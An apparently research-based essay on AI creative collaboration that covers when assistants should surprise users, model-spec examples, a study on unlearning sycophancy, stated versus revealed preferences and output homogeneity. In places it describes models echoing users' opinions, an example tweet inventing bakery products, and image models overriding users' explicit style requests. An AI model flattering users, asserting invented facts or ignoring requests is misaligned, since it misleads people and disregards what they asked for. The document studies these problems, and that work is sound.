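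A study of LuminAI, a virtual dance partner, came closer to testing uninvited contributions. Rezwana and Maher report that people had a worse experience when they took turns leading with the system, because they disliked the AI taking the lead. However, someone reading a poem can put it aside, unlike a dancer, who has to respond to a partner at once.

### "Delightful surprise"

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes a version of this view. Under the heading "Be creative", OpenAI asks the model to aim for "delightful surprise" in work such as brainstorming, entertainment and artistic collaboration. The model should sometimes take risks instead of choosing the safest or most predictable option, but not at the expense of truthfulness, clarity or usefulness.

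In one example, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about property in Las Vegas. "The House Always Wins" is an acceptable suggestion and "homes in vegas" is a violation. The acceptable answer offers three names and explains the reference or idea behind each.

In another example, a bakery asks for a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. A tweet that only restates the offer is a violation. The recommended response contains three tweets, each with a short label. One features particular pastries, another presents them as a gift for mothers, and a cheeky one suggests that the reader is already Mom's favourite. The assistant then asks whether the bakery wants to include anything about its brand.

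The response combines several of the five views. The assistant supplies ideas, presents them as alternatives and asks a question only after the user has something to react to. The user can choose a tweet without answering the question.

The first tweet also poses a risk that OpenAI doesn't discuss. It advertises cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, although the bakery never said what it sells. Unlike a new angle, which is a creative choice, a list of products is a factual claim, and if it's wrong, customers may come in for something the bakery doesn't sell.

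The user then asks the assistant to mention free shipping on orders over $80, and the assistant returns one tweet, based on the gift idea. The user hadn't picked that idea, so the assistant has made another creative choice, this time without saying so.

The guideline may no longer have this wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning it, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't list. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI then retired much of its detailed style guidance in the October 2026 version. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Model Spec as partly a target, so the examples show what the company wanted but not necessarily how ChatGPT behaved.

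More generally, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so giving only one may be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. For the retirement poem, a standard tribute with one odd word would be too literal, and a poem that no guest could connect with the father would be too liberal.

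Anthropic's *Storytelling sidekick*, a sample prompt for developers, includes a request for "imaginative plot twists". Developers can use it to build a storytelling product, but it isn't a general rule for Claude.

### What an assistant's own style can mean

Calling a choice the assistant's own can mean that it is a trained habit, a deliberate choice for this piece, or part of a stable manner across many pieces. Suppose the user has said that their father drove the 6.12 for forty-one years. A trained habit might produce this:

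> For forty-one years you have shown us the way,
> So here's to your rest at the end of the day.

The assistant would write almost the same lines for a retiring dentist. Habits like this also make different users' poems resemble one another.

A deliberate choice starts from something in the request:

> We are sorry to announce that the driver of the 6.12
> will from Friday be calling only at
> the shed, the armchair and the shed.

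A station announcement suits a father who drove trains. The guests will recognise the form, which is unusual but easy to follow when read aloud. The choice may still be wrong, since the father might dislike being teased, but the user can see the reasons for it and disagree.

An assistant with a stable manner might write everything in short, flat sentences that end on an object:

> He hung up the coat.
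> He put the flask on the shelf.
> The flask is still there.

An assistant might write about a wedding or a new baby in much the same style. Some readers would admire this, and people who commission a poet often want that poet's style. But most people don't choose a general assistant for its poetry. Its own style fits the request only if the user asked for it or chose the assistant because of it.

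One way to tell these apart is to imagine a different request. If the father had been a dentist, the station announcement should disappear, while the couplet and the flask could stay. Only the deliberate choice depends on what the user asked for, so the case for contributing supports only that one.

### Whether agreeableness costs originality

If provoking partners are useful, training an assistant to agree with people may make it less original. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, which they define as repeating a user's preferred answer back to them, and then measured creativity.

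Ling and colleagues took 400 prompts about politics and language research, added an instruction such as "You are a sycophantic assistant", and collected the model's replies. They then removed the instruction and trained the model to make those replies less likely. Ordinary training of this kind tends to suppress openings such as "You are absolutely right!" but leave the agreement that follows, so they gave the first 15 tokens much less weight. In a 115-token reply, this cuts the opening's share of the total weight from 13% to about 1.4%.

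Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions that included the user's own opinion. On average, the share of answers matching that opinion fell from 90% to 49% for Llama and from 91% to 77% for Qwen. Random answers would have matched about 45% of the time, so Llama had almost stopped following the user's view.

The researchers measured creativity in three ways. A word test calculated how far apart in meaning a set of nouns were, a commercial language model scored pieces of creative writing, and a separate preference model chose between writing from the original and retrained models.

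| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word test | 81.6 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Writing score | 40.2 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| Wins against the original model | – | 88.2% | – | 70.5% |

The win rates are high, but no people judged the writing, and the scores rose by only one to three points. A small improvement that appears in most pieces is enough to win most comparisons.

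To check whether any unlearning would have the same effect, Ling and colleagues trained the models to unlearn three other kinds of response. None improved the writing of both models. Unlearning a safety-related target helped Llama slightly, with a 57% win rate, but made Qwen's writing worse. This is some evidence that unlearning sycophancy in particular improves writing.

The word test is less convincing. For Qwen, all three alternatives to removing sycophancy raised the score at least as much. One of them gave Llama its highest word score, 87.2, but halved its writing score to 20.3, so a model can produce more distant words while writing much worse stories.

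Across 30 saved versions of Llama from this training, the less sycophantic ones tended to be more creative (the correlation between sycophancy and creativity was −0.96). But these versions came from different stages of training, and two qualities that both change during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. In the main comparison, a method that left Llama more sycophantic gave it a slightly higher writing score, 42.6.

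Ling and colleagues say they have not definitively established causation. Their results make it plausible that training a model to agree reduces its originality, but the models were small and the study measured agreement about opinions, not drafts. The judges also didn't know what any particular user wanted, so a model could become more original by their standards and still write the wrong poem for this father.

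### Surprise the user did not want

The most common objection is that users may not want to be surprised. "A bit different" is a modest request, and a son or daughter organising a party may be dismayed to receive a station announcement.

Suppose a plain poem is worth 0.7 to any user, while the announcement is worth 1 to a user who enjoys it and 0.2 to one who doesn't. (These numbers are again only for illustration.) If *p* is the probability that the user will enjoy it, the announcement is worth:

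*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

This exceeds 0.7 only if *p* is above 62.5%, so an assistant that can't judge the user's sense of humour should write the plain poem.

The result changes if the user can easily get a plainer version. Suppose users who dislike the announcement ask for one and get a poem worth 0.6 after accounting for the extra trouble. The announcement is then the better first draft whenever *p* is above 25%. If only half of them ask, the threshold is 50%. Users are more likely to ask for the plainer version if they know it is available, so an assistant that offers it should be able to take more risks.

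A second draft can't always fix a creative choice the user dislikes. The user may have no time for a second draft, or may be sending the output straight to a printer. An unwelcome joke about a father's health could also upset the user, and a replacement poem wouldn't undo that.

Another approach is to let users decide how much surprise they want. Moruzzi and Margarido's *Customizing the Balance between User and System Agency in Human-AI Co-Creative Processes* proposes settings for whether the AI pleases or provokes, whether it takes the initiative, and whether it can overwrite the user's work. Users could save their settings or apply them to a single session, which would suit someone who likes provocation in stories but not in a family speech.

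Moruzzi and Margarido don't report testing these settings with users, but people's preferences do seem to vary. In Lin and colleagues' study, 66–73% of people who made things on a computer every week for pleasure preferred the full tool, compared with 54–63% of those who did so for their job. In a chat, a user can get much of the same control by writing "surprise me" or "keep it traditional".

### Contributions the user cannot trace

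Critics also object that users can't always tell what the assistant has added. Suppose the assistant invents a shed for the father in the announcement, and the user assumes that someone in the family mentioned it. When the user reads the announcement at the party, a guest asks what the father does in his shed.

Most of the systems that Rezwana and Maher examined could not have warned the user, because 83% had no way to communicate except through the work itself. A chat assistant can add a note below the poem:

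> I wrote this as a station announcement and made up the shed and the armchair. If you'd like something plainer, I can write a short rhymed version.

In the note, the assistant names the main creative choice, identifies the invented details and offers an alternative. The note is like the labels on the bakery's tweets, which show the user what each version is meant to do.

An assistant can't list every choice it makes, since even a short story contains hundreds. It should mention the choices that shape the whole piece and any invented facts that a reader might take as true. A fantasy story may have no such facts, but in a poem about a real person they include details like an invented shed.

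The note should also describe the choice without claiming to know what caused it. Lin and colleagues point out that a language model's explanations come after the fact and aren't designed to show how it reached a decision. The user can check that the poem is a station announcement by reading it, but reading it can't confirm the assistant's account of why it chose that form.

The assistant should keep the note short and put it after the poem. The guests will hear the poem without an explanation, so the user needs to find out whether it works without one.

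## Whether people can say what they want

When a user asks for something "a bit different", an assistant can ask what they mean or show them drafts. Which is better depends largely on whether the user can say what they want. An assistant that learns a user's taste has a similar choice between letting them describe it in a profile and inferring it from what they choose.

People's stated preferences are what they say they value, and their revealed preferences are what they choose or rate highly. The two can differ even when people are honest. For example, a user may say they value originality and still pick a conventional rhymed tribute every time.

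### Why it may be hard to say

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it. On this account, a user who is asked "Should it be funny?" works out an answer on the spot, and might have reached a different one if the question had been worded differently.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments. When people explain a choice, they tend to rely on a plausible theory of what should have mattered, so their explanation is right only when that theory is correct. A user might prefer the shorter of two poems because it is short, but say they chose it for its warmth. In a later experiment by other researchers, people explained choices they had not made.

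The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", an idea now called tacit knowledge. A daughter may hear at once that a line doesn't sound like her father, yet be unable to state a rule that an assistant could follow. Her preference is still real and may be stable.

More recent evidence about self-knowledge is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways and then describe how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer the process behind the choices and compared it with the descriptions. Across five studies, accuracy varied widely, but people were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. However, the qualities that distinguish two poems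 are harder to list than those that distinguish two homes, such as rent and location.

### What people said and what they rewarded

Chen and colleagues compared stated and revealed preferences in the original PRISM ratings from 2023. The 1,396 people in their analysis first rated how important seven qualities of an AI's responses were to them, including creativity, factuality and safety. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 rated responses.

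Participants rated several qualities as very important, so the researchers looked at which ones each person ranked above the others. They also paired each quality with a feature that a computer could measure in the text. For creativity, this was the variety of the vocabulary. They then estimated how strongly each feature was linked to a person's ratings:

person's weight on a feature = average weight + γ × person's priority for the matching quality

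If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. Its average over the seven qualities was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, although the survey did not ask about length.

People's priorities did mean something, though. Varied vocabulary is a poor measure of creativity, and most of the other features were also poor measures, so Chen and colleagues tried using other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, γ averaged 0.93, so people who gave a quality high priority did tend to prefer models that others considered strong on it. But a stated wish for creativity still doesn't tell an assistant what to change in the text.

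Comments about length were more informative. Participants wrote free-form feedback after each conversation, and the researchers used a set of rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers. If someone asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations and never asked for longer ones, their estimated weight on length would be about 3.1 points lower, roughly 2.5 instead of 5.6. The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' rankings of the seven qualities added no detectable information about this weight.

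Length is the only concrete feature with good evidence. Comments about formatting had no clear link to how people rated lists and headings. The rules also missed about four in five of the requests for shorter or longer answers that a human coder would have found. Participants made these requests after reading some answers, so the result doesn't show that they could have made them at the start.

The reasons people gave for their choices partly fit Nisbett and Wilson's account. People who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually rated it as factual, but the reasons they gave had little to do with the answer's measured features. Longer answers tended to seem more factual, so length may have influenced people who never mentioned it.

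Chen and colleagues also tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers a person will rate higher. A pooled model, which ignored who the person was, got 65.8% of pairs right. The table shows how accuracy changed with other information or a better pooled model.

| Change to the prediction | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
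| Add stated priorities, linked to how others saw each model | +0.02 |
| Add feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add the person's written requests and comments | +0.13 |
| Add which models the person had rated highly | +0.13 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Inferring people's preferences from their ratings therefore worked little better than asking them. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to estimate how much weight one person gave each quality. When the researchers estimated these weights separately from two halves of a person's conversations, the correlation between the two sets averaged only 0.02.

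The material was general chat rather than creative work. Participants discussed their values, a controversial topic or whatever they liked, and the typical answer was 57 words long. It may be easier to say that an answer is too long than to say what is wrong with a poem. The LiteraryTaste study, which did use creative writing, also found that readers' stated preferences were of limited use in modelling their choices.

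### How much of a story's appeal fits into words

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of what readers reward anyone could write down. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with records of how people had received them, such as votes, prizes and acceptances. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three kinds of model:

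- A verifiable model uses only computer programs that check the text. One such program for stories looks at paragraphing and the density of verbs as a rough sign of a plot arc.
- An articulable model adds criteria written in words, which a language model applies to each text. One criterion is whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud.
- A full model also learns directly from the texts and the votes, so it can pick up patterns that no one has described.

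One task was to distinguish stories with at least ten points from those with fewer, using about 96,000 short stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above an unpopular one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column divides each model's gain over 0.5 by the full model's gain.

| Model | Score | Share of the predictable preference |
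|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 0.609 | 37% |
| Articulable | 0.665 | 57% |
| Full | 0.792 | 100% |

Programs captured 37% of what the full model could predict, and written criteria captured about another fifth. Neither form of description captured the remaining 43%. Spangher and colleagues call this a gap but do not claim that it is tacit knowledge.

The written criteria may miss rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice, which the full model weighted more heavily than the articulable model did across 7,236 generated stories. For a prompt about a necromancer, the articulable model ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first because it had escalating tension and a payoff. The full model's top-ranked story was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue.

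The size of the gap depends on how hard the researchers looked for criteria. Adding criteria found by other methods and an allowance for any still undiscovered raised the articulable score to 0.712 and reduced the gap to about 27%. Removing the influence of 70 possible confounders lowered the full model's score to 0.737, although this probably also removed some real signs of quality. For jokes on Reddit, written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference. For an editor's annual list of the best very short stories, the full model did no better than the articulable one, but neither predicted the editor's picks well.

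These figures describe what a crowd rewards, and the researchers treat one reader's personal taste as noise. Language models found many of the criteria by searching labelled examples, so the figures don't show what a reader could say unaided. An individual could express less than the written criteria cover, but could also supply facts that no crowd knows, such as what their father did for a living. Still, the results suggest that an assistant with a long list of well-worded requirements could miss part of what makes a story appealing.

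### What two leading studies assume

In one study, an assistant learned to ask about pictures, and in the DiscoverLLM study, an assistant learned to show options. Neither study settles whether people can say what they want, because each built an answer into its design.

| | Pranav M R and colleagues (asking) | Kim and colleagues (showing) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the simulated user's wishes | A detailed description of a photograph | A list of requirements met by a finished work |
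| What the simulated user can say | Anything in the description, if asked | Only wishes that the conversation has already revealed |
| What the human participants started with | A photograph to recreate, visible throughout | A topic and no target |

In the asking study, the simulated user's satisfaction depended only on details fixed in advance:

value of the result = importance of the details it gets right ÷ importance of all the details

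This formula doesn't account for a wish that someone forms halfway through. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users may also accept a range of results or want the assistant to make some decisions. Their human participants left out details they could see in the photograph, so omitting a detail isn't evidence that the user doesn't know it.

Kim and colleagues made the opposite assumption, so open questions about undiscovered wishes always fail in their simulation. When they told the original Llama model to help users explore, it mainly asked clarifying questions, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Real users might have answered some of those questions.

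The researchers tested four variations of their simulator, but none removed this restriction. They checked whether participants in the 75 human conversations changed their minds or switched between aspects of the work, but did not record what participants could have said before seeing a draft.

Both simulated users start with a complete set of wishes and differ only in whether they can express them. Neither represents the people Slovic described, who form their preferences as they answer.

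### An experiment that leaves the answer open

A fairer test would record what people can say first and then see whether it predicts their choices among drafts they haven't seen. Chen and colleagues propose part of such a design for AI responses in general. They would ask about the same qualities in abstract and concrete terms before people rate anything, and collect more ratings from each person. For poems, the experiment might work like this:

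1. Participants choose a real occasion and supply the facts, such as the father's job.
2. Before seeing any drafts, they describe the poem they want. They also answer abstract questions, such as how original it should be, and concrete ones, such as whether it should rhyme. They can answer "I don't know" or "I don't mind".
3. The researchers prepare pairs of short drafts that use the same facts and differ mainly in one feature.
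4. Participants choose the draft they prefer from each pair, without seeing their earlier answers.
5. The researchers test whether the abstract answers, the concrete answers or a person's first few choices best predict the rest of their choices, compared with a pooled model.

A separate group should skip the second step, because answering a question might itself create a preference. Each feature also needs enough pairs to distinguish a preference from chance. Someone with no preference about rhyme would have only about a 2% chance of choosing the unrhymed draft in at least 15 of 20 pairs. At 20 pairs each, testing four features would take 80 pairs, fewer than the 100 pairs of passages that each LiteraryTaste reader judged.

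The possible results for rhyme would support different ways of helping the user:

| Answer before seeing drafts | Choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "No rhyme" | Mostly unrhymed | The user knew and could say, so a question was enough |
| "No rhyme" | Mostly rhymed | The stated preference was misleading |
| "I don't know" | Mostly unrhymed from the start | The user had a preference but couldn't state it |
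| "I don't know" | Mixed, then mostly unrhymed | The user formed a preference while reading |
| "I don't know" | Mixed throughout | Rhyme doesn't matter to this user |

The same person might fall into different rows for rhyme, length and humour, so an assistant would need to decide whether to ask or show for each feature.

### Asking concrete questions

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence favours concrete questions over abstract ones. An assistant can't easily turn the answer to "How creative should it be?" into lines of verse, but it can directly apply the answers to "Should it rhyme?" and "Can it joke about his age?" Similarly, in a taste profile, "keep poems under 16 lines" is more useful than "concise".

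Concrete questions should also work under either study's assumption. A user who already knows what they want can answer them, and one who doesn't may recognise a specific suggestion. However, the direct evidence covers only length in general chat, and it comes from comments people volunteered rather than answers to questions. The assistant also has to think of the right feature to ask about.

There may be no good concrete question to ask about some qualities. If the user can't say what voice the poem should have, the assistant could write the same opening in two voices and ask which sounds more like something the user would say to their father.

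## What happens when the model's defaults fill the gaps

An assistant can ask about a few details and show two or three versions, but even a short poem involves far more choices than that. The model makes the rest using defaults it learned in training. The result may be good, but it will probably resemble what other users get. Some image models keep to their default style even when the user asks for something else.

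### Why training favours one style

Suppose 60% of readers like lush prose, 40% like spare prose, and the assistant doesn't know which kind of reader is asking. The table shows how many readers get a draft they like.

| What the assistant writes | Readers who like lush prose | Readers who like spare prose | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lush prose every time | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Lush prose 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
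| One draft in each style | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 60% of readers prefer lush prose and 40% prefer spare prose, an assistant that always writes one lush draft satisfies 60% of readers. Varying the style in proportion to readers' tastes satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average, so a developer who looks only at the average for single drafts will choose lush prose. But that choice fails the same 40% of readers on every request. Over ten requests, a reader who likes spare prose would get no spare drafts, compared with about four from an assistant that varied its style. Offering two contrasting drafts serves both groups, although it gives everyone more to read.

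Training on pooled preferences pushes a model towards the single style. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split gives lush prose a score about 0.4 higher than spare prose. A model that only maximises its expected score will write lush prose every time, however small the difference. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original wrote each style half the time, the best policy under this penalty is:

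share of lush prose = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 / β))

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the share from 60% to 98%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to narrow comes from maximising expected reward, and that the penalty only opposes it.

Training can also favour whatever the model already writes most often, which *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes as a rich-get-richer loop. Suppose a model writes a warm poem 60% of the time, a poem in the form of a timetable 20% of the time and a bad poem the other 20%. Both good kinds earn a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the push towards each kind is its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the warm poem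 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the timetable. The warm poem's lead over the timetable therefore grows, even though readers like both equally.

The human judgments may be narrow to begin with. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites evidence that annotators prefer familiar text. Some developers also discard judgments on which annotators disagree. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPSv3, a reward model for images, was trained only on pairs of pictures for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, so a pair that split them 60–40 would have been excluded.

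Models can also lose variety before preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of small open models, through each stage of training. One version first learned to imitate answers from two other models, and this stage alone removed 62% of the original variety in meaning across 15 tasks. Another version, which learned from broader data, had lost 38% by the same stage and lost another 23% of the original variety during preference training.

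For story prompts, 16 outputs from the original model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished versions. In one finished version, the vocabulary became more varied as the stories became more alike, so a reader might not notice the repetition from the prose. A model judge still preferred the finished versions' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

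A default doesn't have to be common in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, to write a story, with no other instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". One model was from the Olmo 3 family, whose training data is public. Only 3.8% of the stories in the data for its later training stages contained any of those words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the other training stories.

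### How similar the results are

The best-known study of this sameness is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, and reported results for 25 models in detail. The researchers measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

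Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgments for each response or pair of responses in a smaller set. Reward models matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed, and those are also the cases where a single score represents people's views least well.

High similarity scores can exaggerate how much responses converge. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original Artificial Hivemind study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some convergence. That study had compared its results with responses to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. Its revised version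 describes that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Counting ideas avoids this difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, the figure can't show that models are less varied than people.

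In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by people and by language models. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the leading models early in 2026. Each comparison was a judgment of which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. A program made most of these judgments and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

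When one of the two candidates was by the same model as the reference, the program usually chose it, 80–90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the program chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. The comparison is partly unfair because the human stories came from many authors, and a single author might also repeat themselves. But stories by different models were also alike. When the reference was by a model, the program chose a human story over one by a different model only 9–17% of the time.

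Poems show a similar pattern. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of each model's rhymes, compared with about 12% in a small collection of published human poems. Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words. The models could write less predictable poems but rarely did unprompted, which suggests that a better request or a different way of choosing drafts could help.

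### When the default overrides the request

A default is easier to defend when the user has expressed no preference. Suppose the user instead asks for a grainy, badly lit picture for the retirement card, showing their father in the cab at five in the morning, not smiling. A model that returns a glowing portrait has ignored the request.

Guo and colleagues tested whether image models follow requests like this. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or a bleak mood. Each image model made one picture from each ordinary caption and one from its altered version. The table shows the average HPSv3 scores for some of the models. The scores in both columns measure the pictures against the ordinary caption, so a low score in the last column suggests the model made the pictures unattractive, as requested.

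| Image model | Ordinary request | Unattractive request |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev with further training for general appeal) | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same model with further training for general appeal | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.1 | 2.7 |

For about 64% of the prompts, the picture DanceFlux made when asked for something unattractive fit that request no better than the picture it made without the request. An AI model judged the fit, and its ratings agreed strongly with people's. The evidence for the other trained models is more mixed. The version of Stable Diffusion trained for appeal made more attractive pictures than its base model, but its success rate on these requests was not significantly lower.

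The reward models help explain the failure. Of the two pictures, HPSv3 picked the one that better fitted the unattractive request only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. HPSv2.1, which guided DanceFlux's training, was right 57% of the time. BLIP, a model that matches pictures to text and has no training on general appeal, was right 97% of the time, so the requests were not too hard to understand. HPSv3 also scored 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise unconventional photographs an average of 5.9 points lower than clean AI-generated pictures of the same subjects, even when the prompt asked for the unconventional style.

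A simple calculation shows how appeal can outweigh a request during training. Suppose a picture's score is:

score = fit to the request + *s* × general appeal

In this made-up example, the grainy picture has a fit of 0.9 and an appeal of 0.2, while the glowing portrait has a fit of 0.4 and an appeal of 1. If *s*, the weight on appeal, is 1, the portrait scores higher, 1.4 to 1.1. If *s* is 0.5, the grainy picture scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9. DanceFlux's training combined scores for appeal and fit in a similar way, and a user can't change that balance afterwards unless the developer provides a control.

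A model's defaults don't have to override the user's request. Nano Banana made polished pictures from ordinary captions and unattractive ones when asked. Flux Krea, which its developers trained on their own team's taste instead of a general standard, followed requests for unattractive pictures better than the other Flux models.

### Automatic prompt rewriting

Defaults can also enter through the prompt. Image models usually learn from long, detailed captions. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, for example, learned from captions that another model wrote. But users tend to type only a few words, so some systems have a language model add detail to the request before the image model receives it.

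Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *POET*, describe how to train such a rewriter:

1. The rewriter turns a short prompt into several longer ones.
2. An image model makes a picture from each.
3. A model judge compares the pictures in pairs for technical quality and fit to the original prompt. For one version of the rewriter, it also compares their visual appeal.
4. Training makes the rewriter more likely to produce prompts like the one with the most wins and less likely to produce prompts like the one with the fewest.

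Rewriting prompts, without changing the image model itself, raised Flux Dev's score from 0.70 to 0.79 on a test of details such as colours, positions and numbers of objects. Human annotators also preferred the pictures from rewritten prompts for quality, appeal and fit.

Annotators can check a picture against the written prompt, but not against details the user had in mind and left out. If a user types "a train driver on his last day", a model that rewrites prompts might add silver hair, a warm smile and a golden sunrise. None of this contradicts the prompt, but the user may be thinking of their father, who was bald and finished on a night shift. The model filled in the missing details as if the user had no preference about them.

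When Wen and colleagues ran a test with simulated users, rewriting the prompt without asking questions brought the pictures slightly closer to a reference image, while asking questions brought them much closer. Rewriting therefore helps, but it can't supply facts that only the user knows. A system could reduce the risk by showing the expanded prompt, so the user can delete the sunrise before the image model draws it.

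### Remedies and their costs

Developers can change what they reward in training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a model on creative writing and then rewarding it for variety across a group of stories. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also aims for responses that are good and varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* divides each reward by how often the model produces that result, so a rare success counts for more. The model then learns to produce results in proportion to their rewards.

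In the example of lush and spare prose, that proportional policy satisfies 52% of readers instead of 60%. Varying the style across users therefore satisfies fewer of them when each sees only one draft, even if every draft is well written. The same variety doesn't have this drawback when it lets one user choose between drafts that really differ.

Skipping the usual training may also lower quality. A version of Olmo 3 trained without the imitation and preference stages kept nearly all of its variety in stories, but the model judge preferred its work to the original model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the fully trained versions. It missed most of the improvement that the usual training brings, but its training included no reward for creative writing, so this doesn't show that variety and quality must conflict.

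Users and product developers usually can't retrain a model, but they can change their prompts. In verbalized sampling, they ask the model for several answers and a probability for each. For the retirement poem, it might list a rhymed tribute at 0.6, a mock job advertisement at 0.2, a station announcement at 0.1 and some less likely ideas. The assistant can then draw one at random or develop two very different ones.

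Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a way to make characters' names less repetitive, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. The model wrote each story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. Drawing from these sets cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. Keeping a record of earlier names and rejecting common ones brought the reduction to 95%.

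The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly. Three readers, including one of the study's authors, did not significantly prefer the original versions to the method's results. But they compared few stories, and they found the original more creative in seven of the ten comparisons with a clear winner, so the test can't rule out some loss of quality. Changing a character's name also leaves the plot unchanged.

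Simpler instructions worked less well. Telling models to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect. Banning each model's 20 most-used names reduced repetition, but models then overused new ones, such as "Hemlock". In English stories, the share of characters with real first names fell from 52% to 20%.

Results for other kinds of writing are also mixed. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. They found no significant rise in the number of distinct ideas, and they did not measure quality. D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories in a group and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. Asking a model for something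 different may change an image more easily than a whole plot.

A third approach is to let the user set the strength of a style, which in the formula for pictures would mean choosing *s*. AttriCtrl, a method that Guo and colleagues discuss, lets users adjust the strength of attributes such as brightness and detail. It covers only a few attributes and was not designed for intentional ugliness. A control also helps only users who know what to change. Someone who lowers the polish without a clear aim may get a worse picture.

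### The case for a polished default

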